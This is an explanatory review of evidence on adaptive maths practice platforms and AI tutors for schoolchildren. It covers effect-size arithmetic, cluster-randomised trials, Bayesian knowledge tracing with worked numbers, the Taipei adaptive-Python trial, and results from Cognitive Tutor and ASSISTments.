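# Adaptive learning platforms and AI tutors: the evidence on children's learning and development

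## What these systems are and how learning gains are measured

Adaptive practice platforms and AI tutors are two kinds of school software that adjust to the individual pupil. An adaptive practice platform estimates what a pupil knows, chooses the next problem to fit, and offers hints that its makers wrote in advance. An AI tutor discusses the problem with the pupil, using a large language model that the tutor's makers have set up to teach. A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write a reply to whatever a user types. Practice software is decades old, and researchers were developing computer tutors in the 1980s. Tutors built on large language models are much newer. Khan Academy, a non-profit with a free practice website, launched its tutor, Khanmigo, in 2023.

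Many pupils also use general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which have no teaching instructions. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, cite a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND in which 54 percent of American middle and high school pupils reported using AI for school.

Much of the interest in AI tutors comes from their low cost. According to *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), intensive tutoring by a person often costs several thousand dollars per pupil per year, while Khan Academy with Khanmigo costs roughly $15. Trials can test whether the cheaper option teaches as well, but the results depend a good deal on how researchers measure learning gains.

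### One wrong answer in three programs

A hypothetical 12-year-old who is behind in maths spends half an hour a day in a small catch-up group, as in the schools of Hamilton County, Tennessee, where Oreopoulos and Low ran a two-year trial of Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The district tests every pupil's maths each term. Khan Academy imports the scores and uses them to place the pupil separately in algebra, number, geometry and statistics, so a pupil who struggles with fractions but not geometry gets easier work in number and harder work in geometry.

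The screen shows 3/4 + 1/6. The pupil adds the tops, adds the bottoms, and enters 4/10.

When a pupil adds fractions incorrectly on an adaptive practice platform with no tutor, the software marks the answer wrong and the pupil can open a hint. Every pupil who opens the hint on that problem sees the same prewritten text, such as an explanation that fractions need a common denominator, even if they understood the method and only made an arithmetic mistake. The software logs the mistake, lowers its estimate of how well the pupil adds fractions, and uses that estimate to choose the next problem. Some platforms also apply a mastery rule, which keeps the pupil on a skill until they meet a set standard, such as three correct answers in a row.

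An AI tutor adds a chat window beside the same problem, where the pupil can type a question or click a ready-made one. Khan Academy configured Khanmigo to withhold answers, so it is likely to reply with a question, such as how the pupil got the 10. If the pupil types that they added 4 and 6, the next message can address that error, perhaps by asking whether 4/10 is bigger or smaller than the 3/4 they started with. The tutor generates these messages during the chat. A pupil who ignores the window or types "idk" gets very little out of it, which is why usage (the time pupils spend on the software, or how often they turn to the tutor) matters so much in this field.

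With a general chatbot, the pupil copies the problem into a separate page and gets back 11/12, probably with the working. The pupil can then read the working and try a similar sum alone, or copy 11/12 into the answer box and move on. Copying the answer is a case of offloading, which means handing the thinking a task requires to the AI. The chatbot is not set up to steer the pupil towards either option, and it chooses a next problem only if asked.

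The categories overlap in real classrooms. Khanmigo is part of a practice platform, so the Tennessee pupils who had the AI tutor also had the adaptive problems and the pre-written help. Staff in 14 of the 18 schools also used some other practice software in the comparison sessions. Oreopoulos and Low therefore warn that their result compares the whole package with ordinary catch-up teaching and does not isolate the effect of the AI tutor.

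### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, researchers decide at random who gets the tool. Pupils who choose to practise more tend to differ from those who do not, in motivation or in help at home, and a plain comparison of users with non-users would mistake the effects of those differences for effects of the software. If the trial is large enough, the groups start out alike on average. A later gap in their scores comes from the tool or from luck, and researchers can use statistical tests to estimate how big a gap luck would plausibly produce.

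Researchers often randomly assign whole classes, grades or schools, which makes the study a cluster-randomised trial. They do this because it is awkward for a teacher to run two versions of a lesson in one room, and because pupils affect one another. In the Danish trial behind *Helping the Many by Tutoring the Few*, researchers randomised 81 whole schools, arranged tutoring for a few kindergartners, and tested all the children. Classmates who were never tutored also got better at decoding words, gaining at least half as much as the group the tutoring was meant for. If the researchers had randomised children within each school, those classmates would have been the comparison group, and their progress would have hidden part of the benefit.

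Assigning pupils in clusters makes a trial less precise. Pupils in one grade share teachers and a timetable, so their scores tend to be similar, and 40 of them provide less information than 40 pupils from 40 schools. The usual formula for the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of pupils, m the number in each cluster, and ρ the share of the variation in scores that lies between clusters. With 2,000 pupils in 50 clusters of 40 and a ρ of 0.1, a trial has about the precision of 400 pupils sampled independently. The Tennessee trial collected 6,902 results (one per pupil per term), but it randomly assigned only 53 grades, 28 to get the software and 25 to go without it.

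### From test scores to an effect size

Tests differ in length and marking, so researchers convert the gap between groups into a common unit:

effect size = (average of the tool group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread. On a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of pupils score within one SD of the average.

Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 pupils to a practice platform and 1,000 to their usual lessons. At the end, the platform group averages 53 points, the comparison group averages 50, and the standard deviation (SD) is 20. The effect size is 3/20, or 0.15 SD. That would move a pupil from the middle of the comparison group to about its 56th percentile.

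Now suppose that only 60 percent of the pupils assigned to the platform ever took part. The 0.15 SD is the effect of assignment, the average over everyone to whom chance gave the tool, whether they used it or not (trial reports call it "intent-to-treat"). If the platform did nothing for the 40 percent who stayed away, the whole gain came from the rest:

0.15 = 0.60 × (effect on participants) + 0.40 × 0

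The effect on participants, or "treatment-on-the-treated", is therefore 0.15/0.60 = 0.25 SD. Similarly, a 3-point average gain across the whole group amounts to an average of 5 points for each pupil who took part. This calculation is wrong if assignment also affected pupils who did not take part, for instance because the teacher had more time for them while the others were at their screens.

Skipping this step and comparing participants with absentees directly would overstate the effect. Suppose the participants averaged 57 and the absentees 47, which fits the group average of 53. The gap is 10 points, or 0.5 SD, twice the true effect. Half of that gap is not due to the platform, because the participants would have averaged 52 without it, 5 points more than the absentees.

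Oreopoulos and Low report that the effect of assignment was about 0.08 SD in the second year of their trial, and that the implied effect of a full year's participation was 0.14 SD. Part of the difference arose because schools move pupils out of the catch-up sessions when their scores rise, and by the last term 40 percent of the sample no longer attended. Oreopoulos and Low kept those pupils in the analysis. Dropping them would have left the software group without the pupils who had gained the most. The effect of assignment is more useful to a district deciding whether to buy the software, because some of its pupils will also leave or never log in.

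An effect size also depends on the SD used as the divisor. If the researchers in the invented trial had recruited only struggling pupils, and their scores had a smaller SD of 12, the same 3 points would have been an effect of 0.25 SD. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, describes a tutoring programme whose effect was 0.23 SD using the comparison group's SD and 0.19 SD using the national SD. Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, found much larger differences across 197 studies of early reading in low- and middle-income countries, where one extra word read per minute equalled anywhere from 0.03 to 0.55 SD, depending on the study. Small differences between effect sizes from different trials therefore mean little.

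The measured gain also depends on the test, and effects are usually smaller on broader and later tests. Pupils take an unaided test without the AI, so the score reflects what they can do by themselves. A delayed test is an unaided test taken days, weeks or months after the practice. A standardised test is a broad test written by someone outside the study, rather than by the researchers or the platform to match the lessons.

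### Two sigma and the human benchmark

The best-known effect size in tutoring comes from *The 2 Sigma Problem* (Bloom, 1984), which summarised experiments by two of Bloom's doctoral students at the University of Chicago, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned pupils in grades four, five and eight to three kinds of teaching and taught them probability or cartography in 11 lessons over three weeks. Some pupils had ordinary lessons in a class of about 30. Others had the same lessons with "mastery learning", meaning short tests, correction of what each pupil had missed, and a second test. The rest had a tutor, alone or with one or two others. The average tutored pupil finished about two SDs (two sigma) above the average of the ordinary class, ahead of 98 percent of it. The average pupil under mastery learning finished about one SD above. Bloom thought one-to-one tutoring too costly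 for most societies, and the "problem" of the title was to find a way of teaching groups that worked as well.

People in educational technology have long cited the two-sigma figure. In 2023, for example, Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, promoted Khanmigo in a talk called "The Two Sigma Solution".

Paul von Hippel, a policy researcher at the University of Texas, re-examined the two dissertations in *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024). He found small, well-designed experiments and a real two-SD gap, but tutoring was only one of its causes. Anania and Burke chose topics the pupils had never studied and tested them on exactly those topics. Tutored pupils who scored below 80 or 90 percent on a quiz got correction and a fresh quiz, which by Burke's account gave them about an hour more teaching a week than the ordinary class. The tutors had special training, and their sessions replaced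 class altogether. The mastery-learning pupils, who had the quizzes and correction but no tutor, gained about 1.1 SD, which leaves roughly 0.9 SD for the tutoring. That is about what one would expect on a narrow test, since a 1982 review of 65 tutoring studies found an average of 0.84 SD on narrow tests written by the studies' own researchers and 0.27 SD on standardised tests.

Nobody has replicated the two-sigma result, a gain of two standard deviations from tutoring. One of the 65 studies in the 1982 review, a study of 32 pupils, found a gain that large, and none of the 96 studies in a 2020 review did.

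The usual benchmark for ordinary school subjects is an effect of about 0.3 SD, which takes an average pupil to about the 62nd percentile. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2024), in *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning*, pooled 89 randomised trials of human tutoring and found an effect of 0.288 SD, with nearly the same figure for literacy and for maths. Loeb and Robinson, in *Tutoring*, give a slightly higher range of pooled estimates, from 0.29 to 0.37 SD.

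That benchmark overstates the effect of tutoring as large school systems deliver it. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) found a pooled effect of 0.42 SD across 265 randomised trials. Among American programmes evaluated with standardised tests, the effect was 0.21 SD for those serving 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 SD for those serving 1,000 or more. Larger programmes tended to assign more pupils to each tutor and hold fewer sessions, and there were signs that they were delivered less well.

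Recent results are weaker still. One very large trial, described by The Hechinger Report, compared 9,000 pupils randomly assigned to tutoring with 11,000 others. The University of Chicago Education Lab (2025), which ran the trial with the research organisation MDRC, found that tutoring helped on average but that pupils got far less of it than they would need for the full benefit. Pedro (2026), in *About tutoring*, reports that a large online programme studied by Elizabeth Huffaker and colleagues had no positive effects. An AI tutor that falls short of 0.3 SD across a whole district may still match human tutoring at that scale.

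Kraft (2020) compiled 747 randomised trials of education programmes that used standardised tests and found a median effect of 0.10 SD. The median was 0.24 SD in samples of 100 pupils or fewer and 0.03 SD in samples above 2,000. Psychologists had long followed Jacob Cohen in calling 0.2 SD small and 0.8 SD large, but he based those labels on a few laboratory experiments, mostly with undergraduates. For school achievement, Kraft proposed calling effects small below 0.05 SD, medium from 0.05 to 0.20, and large from 0.20 upwards. By around age ten, pupils gain 0.40 SD or less in a school year, so 0.10 SD is worth at least a quarter of a year. In *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, Kraft (2023) found that 36 percent of the effects in such trials were below 0.05 SD. On Kraft's scale, the Tennessee result of 0.06 to 0.08 SD is a medium effect, and a respectable one for a trial with well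 over 2,000 pupils.

### How much evidence there is

The most careful count of trials of the newer tools comes from a November 2026 review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues. It covers a repository of research on AI in schools kept by Stanford University's AI Hub for Education, which held 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026, about twice as many as nine months earlier. Only 52 met the review's standard for strong causal evidence, meaning the study's design could show that the tool caused the difference in outcomes. Of those, 42 concern tools for learners and 12 concern tools for educators, with two papers in both groups.

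Walker and colleagues screened the 868 papers added to the repository since the previous review. Of these, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments, which compare similar groups without random assignment. A language model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, rated 185 of the 201 from 1 to 3 on eight points, including whether the groups were alike at the start and whether the outcome measure was reliable. A score of 1 on any point excluded a paper, which left 81. Human readers then assessed these 81 papers and the other 16, which the reviewers had found while preparing the report and exempted from the model's screening. The readers accepted 32 of the 97, which joined 20 from the earlier review.

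Of the 42 papers on learners' tools, the review's tables list 17 that involve school pupils, and none set in the first four grades. The rest are about university students or other adults. Five of the new papers include American school pupils, whereas the previous review found none. Only two of the five are randomised trials, one with 58 high school pupils and the other with 6,997 pupils in grades six to eight.

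The screen has gaps, several of which Walker and colleagues acknowledge. The repository draws mainly on preprints, so it can miss work that appeared only in a journal. The language model may have rejected a sound study before any person saw it. In the previous round, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, noted that their search required the words "AI" or "artificial intelligence", which favours recent papers. Barnard and colleagues observe that a tool may have changed by the time its results come out. The November review covers papers only up to 30 June 2026, so the two-year Tennessee trial, which appeared in August, is not among the 52.

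Fesler and colleagues deliberately excluded tutoring software from before large language models, which is the largest omission from the Stanford count. The November update considered only generative AI, which composes new text or images. Most trials of adaptive practice platforms, which researchers have been running for two decades, are therefore not counted.

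## How adaptive platforms choose a pupil's next problem

The adaptive practice platforms that the Stanford count mostly leaves out all work in roughly the same way. The software places a new pupil at a starting level and estimates how well the pupil knows each skill. After every answer, it updates the estimate, picks the next problem to match, and checks whether the pupil should move on to a new skill.

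### Placement

Some platforms import scores from school tests, as Khan Academy did in Tennessee, while others give their own test. Mindspark, a maths platform from the Indian company Educational Initiatives, gives every pupil a short diagnostic test at first login to find the grade level at which they can answer most questions. The pupil starts at that level, whatever grade they are enrolled in.

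Pupils can work well above or below their grade level. De Barros and Ganimian (2023), in *Which Students Benefit from Computer-Based Individualized Instruction?*, studied 15 state schools in Rajasthan where the average sixth-grader worked at a fourth-grade level, with some at a second-grade level and others at a seventh-grade level. A short test can include only a few questions on each skill, so the first estimates of a pupil's level are rough, and the software has to correct them from the pupil's later answers.

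### Bayesian knowledge tracing

The classic way to do this is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994. The model supposes that, for each skill, a pupil either knows it or does not. Nobody can observe this directly, so the software keeps a probability that the pupil knows the skill and revises it after each answer. It needs four numbers per skill:

- the prior, the probability that a pupil knows the skill before the first problem
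- the learning rate (t), the probability that a pupil who does not know the skill picks it up between one problem and the next
- the slip rate (s), the probability that a pupil who knows the skill answers wrongly anyway
- the guess rate (g), the probability that a pupil who does not know the skill answers correctly anyway

Developers usually estimate these numbers from the answers of past pupils. *pyBKT* (2021) describes a programming library that does so.

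Let P be the current estimate. The update has two steps. The software weighs the answer, giving an intermediate value K:

after a correct answer: K = P(1 − s) / [P(1 − s) + (1 − P)g]

after a wrong answer: K = Ps / [Ps + (1 − P)(1 − g)]

Then it allows for the chance that the pupil learned something from the problem:

new P = K + (1 − K)t

If the prior is 0.3, the slip rate 0.1, the guess rate 0.2 and the learning rate 0.1, then 30 of 100 pupils adding their first pair of fractions know how, and 27 of them get it right. Of the 70 who don't know how, 14 guess correctly. Pupils who know the skill give 27 of the 41 correct answers, so K, the probability that a pupil who answered correctly knew the skill, is 27/41, or 0.66. The learning step adds a tenth of the remaining 0.34, raising the estimate to 0.69. A second correct answer raises it to 0.92, and a third to 0.98.

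| Correct answer | Estimate before | After weighing the answer | After the learning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.659 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.910 | 0.919 |
| 3 | 0.919 | 0.981 | 0.983 |

A wrong answer at the start would have cut the estimate from 0.30 to 0.15. A wrong answer after the three correct ones cuts it only from 0.98 to 0.89, because the formula then gives a high probability that the error was a slip.

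The standard model assumes that a pupil never forgets a skill, according to the survey *Knowledge Tracing* (2022), so an estimate of 0.98 in October is still 0.98 in March if the pupil has not practised in between. Later versions add a forgetting rate, which *StanBKT* (2026) includes among its parameters. The standard model also uses the same four numbers for every pupil and treats each skill as unrelated to the others.

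### Lucky guesses and copied answers

One lucky guess does little lasting harm. With the numbers above, it raises the estimate for a pupil who does not know the skill from 0.30 to 0.69, and a wrong answer on the next problem brings it back to 0.30. If the true guess rate is 0.2, three lucky guesses in a row happen only once in 125 tries on average.

The software overestimates what a pupil knows when its guess rate is too low for the type of question. On true/false questions, a pupil who knows nothing is right half the time, so one in eight such pupils gets the first three right. If the software uses a guess rate of 0.2, it then estimates a 0.98 probability that the pupil knows the skill. With the correct guess rate of 0.5, three correct answers give only 0.81, and the pupil needs six in a row to pass 0.95, a common threshold for mastery.

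Answers copied from an AI cause errors in the model that are harder to fix. A pupil who copies from a chatbot is right about as often as a pupil who knows the skill, so a correct answer does not help distinguish the two. If the guess rate were 0.9, the same as a knowledgeable pupil's success rate, a correct answer would not change K. But the software cannot tell copied answers from honest ones and applies a guess rate of 0.2 to both. Three correct copied answers raise K to 0.98, and the platform moves on to work that depends on a skill the pupil does not have, which gives the pupil more reason to copy. If developers later re-estimate the model's four numbers from those logs, the copied answers will also distort the estimates for pupils who did their own work.

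There is some evidence that pupils copy enough to matter. Walker and colleagues summarise a study by Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) of an adaptive maths platform used in American schools and colleges. After ChatGPT's release, learners spent less time on text practice problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs, which are not. They also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests. The researchers did not observe copying directly, but it would explain both results. Supervised tests also give a platform reliable answers for correcting its estimates.

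### Choosing the problem

Knowledge tracing estimates whether a pupil knows a skill. It does not rank the problems within the skill, because the standard model has no difficulty setting for individual problems, as *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) notes. Item response models, which come from the design of tests, do have one. In the simplest version each problem has a difficulty b, each pupil has an ability θ on the same scale, and

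probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A pupil whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73 percent for a pupil one unit above the difficulty and 88 percent for a pupil two units above. A platform can therefore pick problems that a pupil should get right at a chosen rate, such as about three times in four.

Test designers can assume that a pupil's ability stays constant for an hour, but a practice platform has to allow for it changing as the pupil learns. One method adapts the Elo system used to rate chess players. The software raises its estimate of the pupil's ability after a correct answer and lowers it after a wrong one, with larger changes when the result was unexpected. *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) compares this approach with knowledge tracing.

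Platforms also need a prerequisite map, which records which skills depend on others. For example, adding 3/4 and 1/6 requires equivalent fractions, which require multiplication facts. When a pupil keeps failing at one skill, the software can give problems on its prerequisites. On Mindspark, a sixth-grader who struggles with fractions may get exercises on basic number sense from a lower grade.

*Prerequisite Structure Discovery in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2024) describes a more automatic use of such a map. The software keeps a pool of exercises for each learner, adds new skills as the learner succeeds on the ones they depend on, and drops exercises that have become too easy. Within the pool, it favours exercises on which the learner's success rate is rising. An exercise that a pupil has recently gone from mostly getting wrong to mostly getting right is therefore favoured over one the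 pupil always gets right or always gets wrong. The software chooses using a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that mostly repeats the choices that have worked best but keeps trying others. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2013) described an early version for seven- and eight-year-olds, who practised breaking numbers into parts by paying for objects with coins and notes. A price made of the digits 1, 2 and 5 counted as easy because one coin or note matches each digit, while a 3 or a 7 needs more than one.

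All of these methods reduce an answer to right or wrong. Diagnostic questions get more out of a wrong answer. They are multiple-choice questions whose wrong options each match a known misconception. For 3/4 + 1/6, the options might be:

- 11/12, which is correct
- 4/10, from adding the tops and adding the bottoms
- 4/12, from finding the common denominator but leaving the tops unchanged
- 3/24, from multiplying the fractions

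On a multiple-choice question asking for 1/2 + 3/10, a pupil who picks 4/12 has probably added the numerators and added the denominators, while one who picks 4/10 has probably used the common denominator without converting 1/2. These pupils need different next problems. A pupil can also pick 4/12 at random, so a platform should check with a second question before acting on the diagnosis. Good wrong options have to be written by people who know which mistakes children make.

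### When to move on

A mastery rule determines when a pupil moves on from a skill. Platforms that use knowledge tracing usually move the pupil on when the estimate passes a threshold such as 0.95, while others require a run of correct answers. If the required run is three, both rules give the same result for the pupil in the worked example, who passes 0.95 on the third correct answer. The results differ for other pupils, because a pupil with a prior of 0.7 needs only two correct answers to pass 0.95 and one with a prior of 0.05 needs four.

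Both rules can hold back pupils who know a skill and pass pupils who don't. With a slip rate of 0.1, only 73 percent of pupils who know the skill would answer their first three problems correctly, and the rest would do extra practice they may not need. A pupil guessing at random on true/false questions would get three in a row right after 14 questions on average.

There is little evidence that rules of this kind raise scores. De Barros, Ganimian and Venkatachalam (2021), in *Which Students Benefit from Independent Practice?*, randomly assigned 4,461 pupils in grades four to seven at Indian private schools to one of two versions of a maths program. In one version pupils moved to the next unit when they finished the current one, and in the other they had to complete practice exercises first. After six months the extra practice had no effect on maths scores, and the large sample made this a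 precise result. However, pupils only had to finish the exercises, which is a weaker requirement than reaching a standard. In one American trial that Walker and colleagues review, an AI tutor raised scores on the practised material only where pupils also had to get three answers right in a row.

Pupils can also skip the problems the software chooses. *Combating effort avoidance in computer adaptive practicing* reports an experiment with more than 150,000 users of an adaptive practice platform for primary schools, in which the skip button appeared after 0, 3, 6 or 9 seconds. After 14 weeks, the delay had made no difference to learning on average.

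### Signals from attempts and chats

Pupils' questions to AI tutors give platforms a new source of information, because they show more than a right or wrong answer does. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses this information to teach Python programming.

Ordinary knowledge tracing failed on Chung and colleagues' programming platform because pupils had to solve each problem before continuing, so all of them eventually got it right. Hardly any succeeded on the first try, since a missing bracket can make a program fail. The researchers counted tries instead, but some pupils resubmit after changing only the spacing, so they had a language model count only the submissions that changed the program's logic. This count explained 14 percent of the variation in learning outcomes, compared with 8 percent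 for the raw number of tries.

Their model of the pupil is also richer than "knows" or "does not know". It tracks E, the number of serious tries a pupil would need on a standard problem, and supposes that E falls with practice towards a floor c:

new E = (E − c) × e^−τ(1.2 + d) + c

Here τ is the pupil's learning speed and d is the difficulty of the problem just solved, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). Suppose a pupil needs 5 tries, has a floor of 2 and a speed of 0.2. The expected number of tries falls to about 4.4 after an easy problem and about 3.3 after a very hard one. Chung and colleagues assumed that harder problems teach more, and they designed the model by hand to fit patterns in a small pilot study.

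A pupil's speed and floor are unknown, so the software keeps a set of plausible values from earlier pupils and gives more weight to those that best predict the observed number of tries. This works like knowledge tracing, but with more than two possible states. To choose a problem, the software simulates the next ten problems 50 times for each of the four difficulty levels and picks the level that best matches the pupil's progress. The target is an easy problem while more than 60 percent of the distance to the floor is left, and a very hard one once less than 20 percent is left.

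At the start of each module, the software uses a pupil's chats with the tutor, along with timings and earlier tries, to predict whether the pupil is a fast or slow learner. A language model scores the chats from 1 to 10, giving high scores for asking why something works and low scores for asking for the answer. In the pilot data, adding the measures that came from a language model raised the chance of ranking a random fast learner above a random slow one from 64 to 72 percent.

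The improvement in prediction had much less effect on the choice of problems. In simulations, the full system scored 0.942 out of 1 for matching difficulty to the pupil, compared with 0.935 when the prediction left out the language model's measures. The simulations also treated the model's own assumptions about learning as true.

### The Taipei trial

Chung and colleagues ran the best available test of problem choice on its own. In 2025, 1,047 pupils at ten Taipei high schools enrolled in a five-month Python course and were randomly assigned to one of two groups. Both groups had the same videos, the same bank of 40 problems per module and the same AI tutor, which was built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and told not to give direct answers. One group worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other group. At the end of the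 course, all pupils sat a two-hour handwritten exam without devices.

Among the 770 pupils in the main analysis, the adaptive group scored 0.15 SD higher (margin of error roughly 0.02 to 0.28 SD), or about 3.5 points out of 100. As they had specified in advance, Chung and colleagues left out 94 pupils who did not take the exam and 29 whom markers had flagged for cheating. They also left out 154 final-year pupils on a shortened course, because delays had kept the algorithm switched off for about half of it. With those pupils included, the effect falls to between 0.11 and 0.12 SD and is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

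Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while pupils who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.01 SD), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pupils at less selective schools gained 0.17 SD and those at more selective schools gained 0.04 SD, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Chung and colleagues attribute the gain to engagement. The two groups completed almost the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent longer on them and made more attempts. According to The Hechinger Report, the adaptive group practised for about an hour per module, against half an hour or less in the fixed group. In a statistical analysis that separated the effect of practice time from other effects, time accounted for practically all of the gain. The language model also scored the adaptive group's conversations with the tutor higher.

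Nobody randomised practice time, however, so a third factor could have affected both the time and the scores. Chung and colleagues calculate that a moderate one would be enough to remove the result. A simpler explanation is that the algorithm gave its group harder problems on average, which may have raised scores and also taken longer. Chung and colleagues checked this in the pilot, which had randomised difficulty, and found no significant link between harder problems and exam scores. But the pilot data came from 28 learners, many of them university students, which is far too few to rule out an effect of 0.15 SD. Another pilot result does count against difficulty as the cause, because harder problems seemed to help only learners who already knew some Python, whereas in the main trial it was the beginners who gained.

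The trial cannot show that the chats helped, because the comparison group had no adaptive order at all. Testing that would have required a third group with an adaptive order but no signals from the language model. The headline claim that the gain equals six to nine months of schooling is also unreliable. It comes from dividing 0.15 SD by pupils' yearly progress on tests of general skills in richer countries, but this exam covered one course. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The pupils had also volunteered for a course that could strengthen their university applications.

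### Other comparisons of adaptive and fixed practice

Two large trials in ordinary school subjects found no average gain. In one, De Barros and Ganimian randomly assigned 1,528 pupils in grades six to eight to two versions of Mindspark. One version gave exercises at the level found by a diagnostic test, and the other gave only exercises for the pupil's enrolled grade. After nine months the level-matched group was 0.05 SD ahead, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among pupils who started in the bottom quarter, the level-matched group was 0.22 SD ahead. The typical pupil had used the software for only five and a half hours, and the schools select pupils by entrance exam. The trial may therefore understate what matching could do for pupils further behind. Nearly 30 percent of the sample missed the final test, at similar rates in both groups.

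In Dutch secondary schools, Van Klaveren and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of adaptive versus static practicing on student learning*, compared an adaptive practice program with a static one. The adaptive group got harder exercises, practised for longer and answered fewer questions correctly, and their test scores were no better on average. Stronger pupils did better with the static program, by 0.08 SD. This is some evidence against the engagement explanation of the Taipei result, since the adaptive software here also led to more practice on harder problems but did not raise average scores.

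In both Taipei and Rajasthan, choosing problems adaptively helped pupils most when they were new to the subject or behind in it. A fixed order or a grade-level syllabus probably suits stronger pupils well enough.

Smaller trials add little evidence. Chung and colleagues list 31 earlier comparisons, of which 16 found a significant benefit, some of them only for certain learners. Many of those 16 compared the adaptive order with a random one, which no teacher would use, or tested a whole platform together with teacher training. Four of the listed trials compared an adaptive order with a simpler but sensible one in school maths, and none found a significant difference. Each had fewer than 100 pupils, so they could easily have missed an effect the size of the one found in Taipei.

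The most favourable results with young children come from the French researchers behind the money exercises, who tested their own software. Clément, Sauzéon and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Performances and Motivation in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, tested their bandit algorithm with 265 second-graders and found that it beat a sequence designed by an expert. They also found that a playful feature helped children on personalised sequences but harmed those on fixed ones. A French thesis on the same family of algorithms, *Personalisation Adaptative de Séquences Pédagogique à l'aide d'Apprentissage Automatique*, reports better learning and motivation in trials with about 1,000 pupils, and a larger benefit when children could make some choices themselves.

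## What adaptive practice platforms achieved in school trials

In most field experiments, maths practice software raised scores by 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations, according to Oreopoulos and Low. One of their main sources is *Upgrading Education with Technology* (Escueta, Nickow and colleagues, 2020), a review of randomised trials and similar studies that Oreopoulos co-wrote. MIT News, summarising 126 studies, reports that software for practising particular skills did well, above all in maths, while schemes to give pupils computers or cheaper internet access generally left test scores unchanged and in some cases lowered them.

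Intelligent tutoring systems are the more elaborate software from before large language models. They give structured hints and hold pupils to a mastery rule. Oreopoulos and Low put the systems' average effect on standardised tests in about the same range, citing a 2016 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) by James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher. Kulik and Fletcher found much larger gains on tests that matched the lessons closely, as older reviews did for human tutoring.

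Both reviews predate AI tutors, and none of the platforms in the trials below had one. A trial of a whole platform measures the combined effect of the software's choice of problems and anything that comes with it, such as teacher training, reports for the teacher and timetabled hours in a computer room.

### Cognitive Tutor Algebra

Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, from the American company Carnegie Learning, is a full course with its own textbook. In the blended version, pupils spend three periods a week on textbook work with their teacher and two in a computer lab, where they move to the next section once they meet the software's standard for mastery.

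*Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Pane and Sales, 2018) describes a trial in which RAND researchers tested the course in 73 high schools and 74 middle schools across seven states. About 25,500 pupils took part. The researchers matched schools with similar characteristics, then randomly assigned them to the course or to their existing algebra teaching. Each school stayed in the trial for two years, with a new group of pupils in the second.

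*Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale* (IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education) compares standardised algebra test scores in schools with and without the course. Scores did not differ significantly in the first year. In the second year, high schools with the course were about 0.2 standard deviations ahead, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 58th percentile. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically significant, possibly because fewer pupils took part.

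The second-year pupils were new to the course, so they had not had longer to benefit from the software. Israni and colleagues examined the software's logs for 18 of the high schools and found that these pupils practised less and followed the programme less closely than the first-year pupils, although their teachers had already used it for a year. The median pupil spent 33 hours on the software in the first year and 24 in the second, and completed 228 problems instead of 309. More schools asked for their own order of topics, and teachers more often moved pupils on before they had met the software's standard for mastering a section.

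Israni and colleagues estimated that moving pupils on early probably lowered their scores, but the pupils they compared had not been randomised. In an earlier analysis of the same trial, by contrast, the pupils most likely to master their sections seemed to gain less from the course than others did. The mastery rule therefore looks like a poor explanation for the second-year gain. Teachers may have become better at combining the software with their lessons, though this cannot be confirmed from the logs.

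The gain may also be partly due to chance. The What Works Clearinghouse, the federal body that rates education research, did not count it as statistically significant in *Cognitive Tutor* (2016) after adjusting for the number of results tested, because testing several results makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. The report rates the algebra course as having "mixed effects". Across the five studies it judged acceptable, with 12,182 pupils, the average gain was 4 percentile points, and individual results ranged from a loss of 7 to a gain of 19.

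In eight high schools in Baltimore County, researchers randomly assigned pupils to Carnegie Learning's geometry course or the standard course and had the same teachers teach both. Among the 669 pupils in the analysis, those assigned to Carnegie Learning's course scored 8 percentile points lower on the district's geometry test. Many pupils dropped out of the study, but the difference was statistically significant. It suggests that a method that works for algebra may not work for the next course in the series.

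### ASSISTments

ASSISTments is a free homework tool from Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts. It is less adaptive than the other platforms because the teacher chooses the problems. Pupils enter their answers online, find out at once whether they are right, and can open hints. The teacher gets a grid showing how each pupil did on each problem and which wrong answers were common, and can use it to decide what to go over in class. Teachers can also set "skill builders", sets of similar problems with a mastery rule.

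Maine gives every seventh-grader a laptop to take home, so a trial there could test online homework without excluding pupils who had no computer. In *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement*, Roschelle, Feng and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned schools either to use ASSISTments, with training for teachers, or to continue with their usual homework. They analysed 2,850 pupils in 43 schools. According to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for ASSISTments* (2024), the effect on a standardised test at the end of seventh grade was 0.18 SD. For pupils who had started below the median, the effect was 0.29 SD, significantly larger than for the rest.

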